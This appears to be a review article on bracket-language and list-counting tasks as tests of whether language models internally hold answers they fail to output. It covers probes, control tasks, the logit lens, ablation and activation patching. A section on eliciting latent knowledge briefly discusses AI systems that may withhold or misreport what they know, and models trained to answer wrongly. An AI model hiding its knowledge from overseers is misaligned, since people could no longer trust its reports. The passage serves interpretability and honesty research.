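# Bracket and counting tasks as tests of whether a model knows more than it outputs

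## Bracket strings, counters and the tools for reading a network

Researchers use bracket and counting tasks, which are small and exactly defined, to study the inside of neural networks. In a bracket task, a network reads a string such as `([{}])` one symbol at a time and predicts which symbols may come next. In a counting task, a language model reads a list and outputs the number of items. In both tasks, a short program can compute the relevant quantity at every step, either the nesting depth of the brackets or the number of items so far. Researchers can therefore compare the true value, the value they read from the network's internal state, and the value the network outputs.

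A model's output does not always match the information in its internal state. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, a list with the word "apple" repeated ten times and asked how often it appears. The model answered 8 on every run, yet a simple linear formula fitted to its internal state recovered the length of such lists almost perfectly. This raises the question of whether the model knew that there were ten.

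Researchers disagree about the answer. Some argue that a late step in the network overwrites a correct count, and others that the count is stored in a form the final layer doesn't pick up. Sceptics reply that a number can be readable inside a network even if the network doesn't use it. Others doubt that a model that merely miscounts is a good stand-in for one that withholds what it knows. All of them rely on the same few definitions and tools.

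### Brackets, depth and the stack

The Dyck language is the set of correctly balanced bracket strings. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) defined Dyck-(k, m) as the set of balanced strings with k types of bracket and at most m brackets open at any time. They limited the nesting with human language in mind, where clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

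The textbook way to check such a string uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. Each opening bracket is added to the stack (a "push"). Each closing bracket removes the most recent one (a "pop"), and the two must be of the same type. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets so far, which Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) describe as the size of the stack in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed. For `([{}])`, an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), the process runs as follows.

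| Symbol read | Stack afterwards (top at the right) | Depth | Closing bracket allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| `{` | `( [ {` | 3 | `}` |
| `}` | `( [` | 2 | `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `)` | empty | 0 | none |

Depth and stack top are different pieces of information. After `([{}`, the depth is 2 and the stack top is `[`. The stack top determines that `]` may come next and `)` may not, which can't be worked out from the depth alone. To predict which symbols may come next, a program needs the stack top and only two facts about depth: whether it is zero, in which case the string may end, and whether it has reached the limit m, in which case no more brackets may open.

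Storing the whole stack takes much more memory than storing the depth. With 20 bracket types and a depth limit of 10, a full stack has 20^10 possible forms, about ten trillion, while depth has only eleven possible values. A transformer, the kind of network discussed here, can look back over the string instead of storing the stack. Yao and colleagues proved that two layers are enough, one to compute the depth and one to find the top of the stack.

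### Counters

With only one bracket type, all the brackets on the stack are identical, so a counter that tracks the stack's size can replace it. A counter language is a set of strings that a simple machine can recognise by raising and lowering one or more counters. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, tested transformers on several counter languages, including a family called Shuffle-k. A Shuffle-k string interleaves k separate bracket strings, each with its own bracket type. Each type must balance by itself, but brackets of different types may cross.

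In the string `([)]`, the counter for round brackets goes 1, 1, 0, 0 and the counter for square brackets goes 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither falls below zero and both end at zero, so the string belongs to Shuffle-2. It does not belong to the Dyck language, because `)` arrives while `[` is on top of the stack. The string `])[(` belongs to neither, since its first symbol takes a counter to minus one. Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, describe Shuffle-k with k stacks instead of k counters, each stack's depth being the value of its counter. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, note that several closing brackets can be legal at once in Shuffle-k. Unlike in the Dyck language, a correct prediction therefore depends directly on which counters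 are above zero. This difference affects what one should expect to find when removing information about bracket depth from a network.

Counting a list takes one counter that only goes up, plus a last step that turns its value into a numeral. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, for instance, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 3 to 15 words inside brackets and asked for a single integer. The models in the bracket and counting studies share little besides their architecture. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer networks with fewer than 140,000 parameters, using only brackets. The counting studies use general-purpose language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, prompted with a question in English.

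### What a transformer computes

For each position in its input, a transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds two results to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the methods for studying such networks, write the update in this form, leaving out a rescaling step:

new state = old state + attention result + MLP result

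Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the contents of each position separately. The output layer follows the last layer and is a table with one row of numbers for each token, or unit of text, in the vocabulary. The network multiplies the final state by each row, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's score. The token with the highest score is the most probable output.

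Each layer adds to the stream, so a count written by an early layer stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The output layer works by multiplying and adding, so a count can be present in the final state and still contribute nothing to the score of the numeral "10" if the direction that carries the count is at right angles to the row for that numeral.

### Probes and how to score them

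A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen quantity from the internal state. A linear probe multiplies the state by a set of weights and adds a constant. Venkatesh wrote 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repetitions of a word, recorded the state at the last token in every layer, and fitted one linear probe per layer, testing it each time on a prompt left out of the fit. Thirteen prompts are few for fitting weights to such a long vector. Leaving one out guards against plain memorising, but a probe tested on a list of ten was still trained on lists of nine and eleven, so it only has to interpolate between them.

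One common score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. In Llama-3.2-1B, Venkatesh found an R² of −0.17 before the first layer and above 0.99 in every layer after it. Researchers call a quantity decodable when a probe predicts it well.

Estimates of a count can have a high R² and still round to the wrong integer. If counts from 3 to 15 are equally frequent, their variance is 14, and an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of about 0.37 items. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding gives the right integer roughly four times in five. At an R² of 0.95, the typical error is about 0.84 items and rounding gives the wrong integer more often than the right one. Rounded accuracy, the share of cases in which the rounded estimate equals the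 true count, is therefore more informative than R². *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a count could be read at every depth of six models. At most of the places measured, though, the linear estimate was off by more than half an item, too much to support the models' exact counting.

Ait Hou and colleagues do report rounded accuracy. Across seven models, their probes gave the right count in 92% to 98% of cases, while the models answered correctly in 30% to 89%. They caution against counting the cases in which the probe is right and the model wrong, and treating each as knowledge the model failed to output. If the probe is right 96% of the time and the model is wrong 70% of the time, both will happen in about 67% of cases even if the two are independent. In all seven models, the observed share was within two percentage points of the share expected under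 independence. The relevant evidence is the probe's accuracy on only the cases the model got wrong, which was 85% to 96%, compared with about 7% for probes fitted to shuffled labels.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a good score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, then built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

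A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the second probe learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is the main reason most work on brackets and counting uses linear probes.

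Hewitt and Liang's control, which uses random tags, does not work unchanged on bracket strings, because a language with only a few symbols has so few tags that almost any probe could memorise them. Tiwari and colleagues scrambled the depth labels instead. Singh (2026) did the same in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, and reports selectivities from 48.8 points for a single bracket type to 85.8 for one of the stacks in Shuffle-6. But scrambled labels leave nothing to learn, so the control probe ends up near chance. This selectivity is therefore closer to accuracy above chance than to Hewitt and Liang's measure, and the two are not comparable.

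A good control targets the particular shortcut that a probe might use. In counting, the obvious shortcut is position, since the tenth apple is also the tenth word of the list. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position in a different task. It trained probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's written reasoning into another run, would lead to the right answer. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the true labels only among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they picked up more than position.

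### The logit lens, ablation and activation patching

The logit lens needs no training. A researcher applies the model's own output layer to the state from a middle layer and looks at which token would rank highest if the computation stopped there. For the list of ten apples, Venkatesh found that "8" became the top digit at layer 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, with "10" still among the top five candidates. Barez and colleagues point out that middle layers may hold information in a format that the output layer does not fit, so if the lens shows no "10" at layer 5, that is weak evidence that the layer holds no count.

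Probes and the lens only read signals in the network. To test whether the network depends on a signal, one has to change the signal and see whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the network causally uses the signal.

Ablation removes something. If w is the direction (of length one) that a probe has found for depth, the researcher subtracts from the state h whatever part of it lies along w:

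h′ = h − (h·w)w

Singh did this in a one-layer model trained on Shuffle-6. The share of strings with every prediction correct fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions did no damage. Singh removed the direction just before the output layer and reran only that layer, so the experiment shows that the final readout depends on this direction but doesn't test the earlier computation. A null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, performance can hold up after an ablation if the network keeps a second copy of the information or reaches the answer by another route.

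Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. For example, the correct next character after the prefix `([{}` is `]`, but changing the `[` to `<` makes it `>`. The researcher runs both versions, copies the state at one layer and one position from the original run into the altered one, and checks whether the output goes back to `]`. In an experiment of this form, Sharma and colleagues got no recovery when they copied the state from just before the second layer's attention, and complete recovery when they copied it from just after. The complete recovery is less impressive than it sounds, as they acknowledge, because by that stage the model has nothing left to fetch from other positions, so restoring the state is bound to restore the answer. The failure before the attention step is the informative result, because it places the retrieval of the bracket type in that step.

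### Two gaps that look alike

Sharma and colleagues titled their paper *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use*, and Venkatesh's title also refers to a dissociation, between representations and outputs. The two findings are different and raise different questions, though both involve a mismatch between what a probe can decode from a model's state and what the model outputs, which is a representation-output gap in the broad sense.

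Sharma and colleagues' basic bracket networks correctly closed 98.2% to 100% of long-distance brackets, those at least ten positions from their opening partner. A probe could decode depth from the state, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. In harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and a depth limit of up to 18, removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. The state holds more than the output needs, which makes this a surplus gap rather than a failure to report depth. The task doesn't require the network to report depth, and long-distance accuracy measures only whether the closing bracket has the right type.

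The counting models show an expression gap, in which the output is wrong but the internal state appears to hold the right answer to the question in the prompt. For ten apples, Llama-3.2-1B outputs 8 and Llama-3.2-3B outputs 14, though the count can be decoded in both. The seven models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested show the same pattern. Garcia (2026) also found it in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, where accurate counts lay almost exactly at right angles to the output layer's rows for the digits.

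The division between bracket models and counting models is not strict. Two of Venkatesh's five models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, count ten apples correctly. Probes on these two models do no better than probes on the models that fail, and in the final layer they do worse, with an R² of 0.86 and 0.84 against more than 0.99 for Llama-3.2-1B. In this small group, how well a probe reads the count does not predict whether the model will output it.

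A readable count in a model that miscounts is not enough to show an expression gap, in which the model had the answer but did not give it. Bracket models can carry a readable quantity that the measured output does not depend on, and the count might be a similar by-product, computed for some other purpose or none. If so, "the model knew" would be the wrong description. An intervention is needed to tell these cases apart, even when a well-controlled probe scores highly.

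### Eliciting latent knowledge

Interest in these small tasks comes largely from the worry that an advanced AI system may have information that the people questioning it lack, and may not report it faithfully. Paul Christiano and colleagues named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define it as designing a training strategy that yields a capable system which honestly reports its beliefs. "Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks, whether or not the system can observe the thing directly. People can only reward answers they can check, so a system trained that way may learn to give the answers that people would rate as true. Those answers match honest ones where people can check, but may differ elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy that uses only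 feedback about behaviour can guarantee honest answers, even if all the feedback is correct. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead use probes to look for patterns in a network's internal state that track the truth even when the output does not.

Such a method is hardest to test in the situations where it matters most. Mallen and colleagues note that when human experts cannot tell the right answer, there is no ground truth against which to measure progress. For bracket and counting tasks, researchers can generate as much ground truth as they need. A few lines of code compute the depth and stack top at every position in a string, and whoever writes a list knows its length. Researchers can also check whether a probe still works on strings longer or deeper than any in the training data, or test it on a network whose algorithm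 they wrote themselves. Tiwari and colleagues compiled a program for balanced brackets directly into a transformer and confirmed that their probe detected the stack in it.

These tasks are convenient but limited. The questioner can count the apples, so a successful probe recovers a number that was already known. Mallen and colleagues trained their models to give wrong answers, but no one trained these models that way, and there is no known reason why they would not output the number themselves.

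## How transformers track nesting and counts

A program that checks brackets updates its stack or counter one symbol at a time. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it has to work out depth by averaging over the earlier symbols. Yao and colleagues designed a two-layer network that does this. Training may not produce the same solution, but researchers can use the design to decide what to look for inside a trained network.

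### How two layers find the stack top

Each bracket enters the network as a vector containing its type, a bit that is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and its position as a fraction of the string length n. The first attention layer gives equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones. It averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, so the result at position i is the depth d divided by i.

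This average does not identify the depth. In the unfinished string `([]{()`, it is 0.33 at position 3, where the depth is 1, and also at position 6, where the depth is 2. The MLP therefore computes a pair of numbers:

(d/i, (m + 2 − d)/i)

Here m is the depth limit, and the MLP gets 1/i from another attention head or from the position encoding. Both numbers have the same divisor, i, so their ratio depends only on d. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step in each layer, then gives every pair the same length, which removes i. If each pair is drawn as an arrow, its angle is arctan(d/(m + 2 − d)), which is different for each depth. With a depth limit of 3, depths 0 to 3 have angles of 0°, 14.0°, 33.7° and 56.3°, wherever they occur in the string.

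The second attention layer uses these codes to look up a bracket. From position i, it scores every position j up to and including i:

score = 20m² × (code at i · code at j) + j/n + 2 × (1 if j is an opening bracket, otherwise 0)

The first term is largest when the two depths are equal, and the factor 20m² means any mismatch lowers the score by at least 2 points. The last term raises the score of opening brackets, and j/n raises the score of more recent ones. The latest opening bracket at the current depth therefore gets the highest score. That bracket is always the top of the stack, because the depth must fall, closing the earlier bracket, before another can open at the same depth.

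The table follows the example string with m = 3 and n = 10.

| Position | Symbol | Depth | Average | Angle of depth code | Score from position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 1.00 | 14.0° | 171.6 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 1.00 | 33.7° | 182.2 |
| 3 | `]` | 1 | 0.33 | 14.0° | 169.8 |
| 4 | `{` | 2 | 0.50 | 33.7° | 182.4 |
| 5 | `(` | 3 | 0.60 | 56.3° | 168.7 |
| 6 | `)` | 2 | 0.33 | 33.7° | 180.6 |

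The lookup selects position 4, so the only closing bracket that may come next is `}`. The final MLP allows `}` and, because the depth is below 3, any opening bracket. At depth zero, the lookup selects a special start symbol, which signals that the string may end.

The two highest scores are close, so ordinary attention would put a weight of about 0.50 on `{` and 0.41 on `[`, blending two bracket types. Yao and colleagues instead use hard attention for this step, which puts all the weight on the highest score. An ordinary network can approximate this by multiplying the scores by a large factor, but the factor has to grow with the string's length n, because neighbouring positions differ by only 1/n.

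In a network built this way, a linear probe would read depth poorly straight after the first attention step, where 0.33 can mean a depth of 1 or 2, but accurately after the MLP, where each depth has a fixed code. Depth would also have a causal role, because the network uses it as the address for the lookup, and a wrong code would retrieve the wrong bracket. But the network would not hold a stack, because position 6 ends up with its own depth and the type `{`, with no record of the `(` underneath.

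Yao and colleagues also describe a network of m + 1 layers that can recognise nested brackets without representing depth. Each layer except the last pairs off the innermost unmatched brackets, and the last checks that nothing is left over. In `([{}])`, the first layer matches the curly brackets, the second the square ones and the third the round ones. This design needs attention to later positions as well as earlier ones, so it doesn't suit a network that predicts the next symbol.

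### Limits on depth and length

The average from the first layer gets harder to use as strings grow. Depth is always even after an even number of brackets, so at position 100 a depth of 4 gives 0.04 and the next possible depth, 6, gives 0.06. At position 1,000, the same two depths differ by only 0.002. If slightly uneven attention puts the average off by 0.005, the error is half a level at position 100 and five levels at position 1,000.

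Michael Hahn proved in 2020, as Yao and colleagues summarise it, that no hard-attention transformer can recognise the Dyck language with unlimited depth, even with a single bracket type. A transformer with ordinary attention also cannot predict the language perfectly if there is a fixed limit on how strongly a small change in its input can affect its output. If opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1, changing one bracket in a string of 1,000 moves the average by 0.002. This difference shrinks as the string gets longer, which makes it harder for a network with limited sensitivity to detect.

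Yao and colleagues get round the result for hard attention by limiting the depth. Layer normalisation can get round the other result because it divides by the size of the vector, which can magnify a tiny difference by a factor that grows with the sequence length n. A two-layer network with layer normalisation can generate the Dyck language without a depth limit if it receives n as an input. The codes for neighbouring depths then lie extremely close together, and Yao and colleagues doubt that training would find this solution. They also proved that even with a depth limit of 2, a hard-attention network needs numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of n, because with less it can't give every position a distinct value.

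The number of layers matters too. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, proved that a one-layer transformer must grow almost in proportion to string length to recognise Dyck-(2, 2). Their proof imagines two people, one holding the symbols at odd positions and the other those at even positions. To decide whether a string of length N is balanced, they must exchange at least N − 1 bits. They could also compute the output of a one-layer transformer together, and this takes a number of bits set by the network's size. A network that gives the right answer must therefore satisfy

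width × number of heads ≥ (N − 1) / (3 × (bits of precision + log N))

In experiments, one-layer transformers of width 256 were nearly perfect up to length 100 and struggled beyond it, while two-layer transformers of width 64 stayed nearly perfect up to length 400. This fits the theorem's general message, but the theorem doesn't explain it. At length 400 and 32-bit precision, the theorem's formula only requires the width times the number of heads to be at least about 4. The one-layer networks were far above that, so they probably struggled because training couldn't find a solution.

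The solution a transformer learns also depends on how it encodes position. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 700 to 1,400. With at least two layers, transformers with every encoding tested were nearly perfect at the training lengths. On the longer strings, only those that received position as a single steadily rising number stayed nearly perfect. Those with the two standard encodings failed because one encoding had no learned vectors for the later positions and the other had not been used at those positions in training.

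### What probes find in trained networks

Some of the first evidence from inside trained networks comes from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) rather than transformers. An LSTM reads one symbol at a time and passes a fixed-size memory from step to step. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained LSTMs to predict which brackets may come next in strings with two to four bracket types. When one of these LSTMs was used to generate every string of up to 10 symbols that its predictions allowed, it produced exactly the 1,619 valid strings that exist for two bracket types.

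A probe with one hidden layer recovered the nesting depth with 100% accuracy from the memory of an LSTM trained on two bracket types. A string counted as correct only if the probe had the right depth at every step. To read the contents of the stack, ten linear classifiers, one for each level, were attached to the LSTM and trained together with it. They worked well, even on strings up to three times longer than those in training. But the training rewarded the LSTM for making its stack readable, so this result can't show that learning to predict brackets alone would have produced a readable stack.

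Finding a stack in an LSTM is also less informative. An LSTM can't look back at the string, so if it closes every bracket correctly, its memory must contain the types of all the open brackets in some form. A probe can only show whether that form is easy to read. A transformer can look back, so it may store depth, the stack or neither. Relying on looking back may make it less accurate on longer strings. With two bracket types and depth limited to 10, the LSTMs in the same study predicted 99.9% of strings perfectly at training lengths of up to 50, and 96.0% at lengths of 102 to 150. The transformers fell from 99.9% to 36.3%, which Bhattamishra and colleagues attribute to position encodings that the networks had not been trained on.

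The second layer of a trained transformer often behaves much as the two-layer design suggests. Yao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, who trained two-layer transformers on the Dyck language and found that the second layer's attention went almost entirely to the top of the stack. The pattern became less regular at greater depths. The finding leaves open whether a depth code directs the attention there.

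Tiwari and colleagues looked for a representation of depth in simpler transformers, with one layer, four attention heads and vectors of 32 numbers. They trained one on Dyck-1, which has a single bracket type, and others on Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. At each position, the network had to mark every symbol that could legally come next. They then recorded the layer's output for 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, using 8,000 to fit probes and 2,000 to test them. A separate probe for each stack predicted its depth at each position. The probes ranged from linear ones to six-layer networks, and they trained a control version of each on randomised labels.

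Even the linear probes were highly accurate, and the control probes stayed close to chance. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the networks learn stack-like representations. They make no claim about causation and leave to future work whether the network's output depends on what the probes read. Since each of these stacks holds only one type of bracket, the probes could only have found counters.

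### Why depth may be easy to read

The networks in this experiment only have to track whether each counter is above zero, not the exact depth. In Dyck-1, that is a single yes-or-no fact. If a probe can distinguish a depth of 3 from a depth of 4, it has found information that doesn't affect the right answer.

The extra information could be a by-product of how the network tests for zero. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-designed networks, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) point out that dividing the depth by the position doesn't change its sign. A network can therefore check whether the average from the first attention layer is above zero without first converting it to a depth. The smallest value it must distinguish from zero is 1/n for a string of n symbols, or 0.02 for 50 symbols. Such a network doesn't need to compute the exact depth. But if its state holds both the average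 and the position, a probe with hidden layers can multiply the two to recover the depth, and a linear probe may approximate it over a short range.

The control with randomised labels doesn't test whether training made nesting depth readable. An untrained transformer also tends to spread its attention fairly evenly, so its state may contain something close to the average. Fitting the same probes to untrained networks would show how much of the accuracy comes from training.

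The ranking of the four languages is another reason for caution. Probe accuracy was higher for the Shuffle languages than for Dyck-1, and rose with the number of bracket types. This is odd if the score measures how well the network has learned to count, because Shuffle-6 requires six counters and Dyck-1 only one. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that each stack in Shuffle-6 is easier to follow because it changes only about once every six symbols. Stacks that receive fewer brackets may also stay shallower, so the probe has fewer depths to distinguish.

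We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by comparing balanced strings of 48 brackets, all equally likely, with Shuffle-6 strings of the same length, in which each of the six types gets 8 brackets in random places.

| Depth | Share of positions, Dyck-1 | Share of positions, one type in Shuffle-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 32% |
| 1 | 14% | 39% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 17% | 6% |
| 4 or more | 46% | 1% |

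Suppose a probe can read only whether the depth is zero, which is all the network needs, and otherwise guesses the most common depth. It would be right at 71% of positions for one bracket type in Shuffle-6 and at 23% in Dyck-1. If it could also tell odd positions from even ones, it would reach 40% in Dyck-1, still far below Shuffle-6. The strings in the actual experiment may not follow these distributions, but Shuffle-6 should still score higher. Much of its advantage could therefore come from how the depth labels are distributed.

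Subtracting the accuracy of a control probe doesn't necessarily correct for this. Singh's selectivity of 85.8 points for one stack in Shuffle-6 means that the control probe scored at most 14.2%. In the example above, always guessing a depth of 1 would score 39%. A control score that low suggests that the random labels did not keep the natural frequencies of the depths, and that the selectivity therefore includes accuracy the real probe could get just by guessing common depths. Accuracy on each depth separately, or on the positions where the depth isn't zero, would be more informative.

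The networks may still have counters. Linear probes did well on all four languages, so some signal that varies with depth is clearly present. It is unclear whether the networks compute an exact count or compute an average for another purpose, from which the count can be recovered.

### Counting in large language models

Large language models learn to count from ordinary text. Most of the evidence that they use an internal count comes from interventions.

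In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) gave models repeated items, as words or in images. They used activation patching and their own tool, CountScope, to find where the models store the count. The state at each item carries the item's place in the sequence, so the state at the fifth item contains something like "five". Hasani and colleagues could extract this information and transfer it to another context, which is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that the signal keeps its meaning when moved. Small counts appeared in the lower layers and larger ones in higher layers, which suggests that the models build up a count over several layers.

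Hasani and colleagues also found that the models rely on separators in the text, such as the marks between list items, and describe these as shortcuts that strongly influence the accuracy of the answer. In an ordinary list, the number of separators rises with the number of items, so a probe that predicts one will also predict the other. If a model tracks separators, a researcher who reads "ten apples" from its state may be reading the number of commas. Researchers could distinguish the two by using lists with irregular separators.

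The most detailed study of a count inside a large model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model doesn't have to output a number, but it does have to count the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. It can't simply count its inputs, because it receives text as tokens, which often span several characters. Given prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

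A linear probe on the state after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not mean the model stores the count along a single line. Despite the high R², the probe's typical error was about 5 characters, the same as for a second set of probes that treated every count as a separate category.

Averaging the model's state over all tokens with the same character count gave 150 average states. Six dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation among them. Within those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve, so the model stores the count as a position on the curve. Spreading 150 values along a straight line would require either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while keeping all the vectors about the same length.

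The depth codes in the two-layer bracket network also turn a number into a direction that attention can match. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, shifted by a small amount. In the bracket network, attention matches equal depths, but these heads respond most when the count is slightly below the width, near the end of the line. The first of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different shifts to tell such cases apart. It represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly separate dimensions, which lets a linear rule compare them. On real text, such a rule separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

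Attention heads in the first layer roughly estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They multiply the number of tokens since the break by an average token length of about four characters, then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five of these heads together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and adding six heads from the next layer raises it to 0.97.

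Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this count. They removed the count dimensions from one early layer and, for comparison, removed the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count dimensions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed them otherwise. If all predictions had got worse, the researchers could have inferred little about what those dimensions were for.

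They also replaced one count with another. In their main example, the current line has 42 characters, the width is 50, and the next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. The model therefore predicts a line break. They changed the state at the last two tokens, in three early layers, according to this formula:

new state = old state − average state for 42 + average state for c

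Varying c could change whether the model broke the line, even when only the six count dimensions were changed. The same method worked for the number of characters remaining. These experiments show that the model causally uses the count, although the replacement test covers only one example sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without a map of the model's internal features, and made little progress. They later realised that they had been training probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. If they had stopped after those first attempts, they might have concluded that the model had no usable count. They also suspect that the mechanism is so clear because the model is good at wrapping lines. Wrapped lines are common in its training data, but requests to count repeated words are probably much rarer.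 A model that answers 8 when the list has ten apples may have a less orderly count, or an orderly one that a later step fails to use.

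## The view that the right count is overwritten before the output

One explanation for the wrong answers is that a model computes the right count in its early layers, but a late layer replaces it with another number. On this view, the model can count but doesn't output the result, so more training in counting would address the wrong problem.

Research on text classification gives a precedent. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models texts to classify, preceded by up to 40 worked examples with wrong labels. They conjectured that the model "knows" the right label but "says" the wrong one. Measured with the logit lens, accuracy rose through the early layers whether the examples were right or wrong, then fell in the late layers if they were wrong. In the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, average accuracy over 14 datasets was 65.5% with correct examples and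 37.4% with wrong ones. Removing every layer after the 16th raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.7% and lowered accuracy with correct ones only to 64.0%. Most of the gain came from removing the late attention heads, since removing the late MLPs alone raised accuracy with wrong examples only to 38.0%.

The late layers clearly made the model's answers worse on those prompts. It is less clear that the model "knew" better, because the examples swapped the labels consistently, and a model that infers its task from the examples would also swap them. Counting is a cleaner case because nothing in a list of ten apples suggests the answer 8.

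### Ten apples in five models

Of the five models Venkatesh tested, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B correctly count ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B both answer 8. The models always output their most probable token, so repeated runs are identical and each prompt is in effect a single observation.

The wrong answers barely change with the length of the list. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for every length from seven to fifteen. Llama-3.2-3B is right up to eight apples, wrong at nine, and answers 14 from ten onwards. Small changes to the prompt can remove the error. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X", but 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. Adding commas between the apples corrects the answers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not those of Llama-3.2-1B.

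Venkatesh argues that commas do not contain the answer, so a model that succeeds with them must also have the count without them. This doesn't quite follow, because the commas may help a model build a count it would otherwise lack. Hasani and colleagues found that models use separators when they count.

The probes give more direct support. In Llama-3.2-1B, they recover the count almost perfectly even at the layer where 8 becomes the leading answer. Their estimates are also better for repeated words, which the model miscounts, than for lists of different words, where it counts ten correctly. In the middle layers, the average error is 0.09 to 0.25 items for repeated words and 0.29 to 0.52 for different ones. If a poor internal count caused the mistakes, the estimates should be worse for repeated words. But the repeated-word prompts differ only in length, which makes them easier to probe, and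 the probe may be reading length rather than a count.

### Finding the layer that writes the wrong number

To find where the wrong number comes from, Venkatesh took the last token's state on entry to a layer, after attention and after the MLP. He or she then used the logit lens to find the highest-scoring number at each point. If that number changed to the wrong answer between the readings after attention and after the MLP, the MLP was labelled the writer. The table shows the main changes for ten apples.

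| Model | Layer | On entry | After attention | After MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 of 16 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22 of 28 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23 of 28 | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26 of 28 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 of 28 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24 of 28 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

In the two models with 28 layers, layer 22 first writes the wrong number, but that write is undone and a later MLP restores it. The writes that last are at layers 14, 26 and 24 of the three models, which is 86% to 93% of the way through each network.

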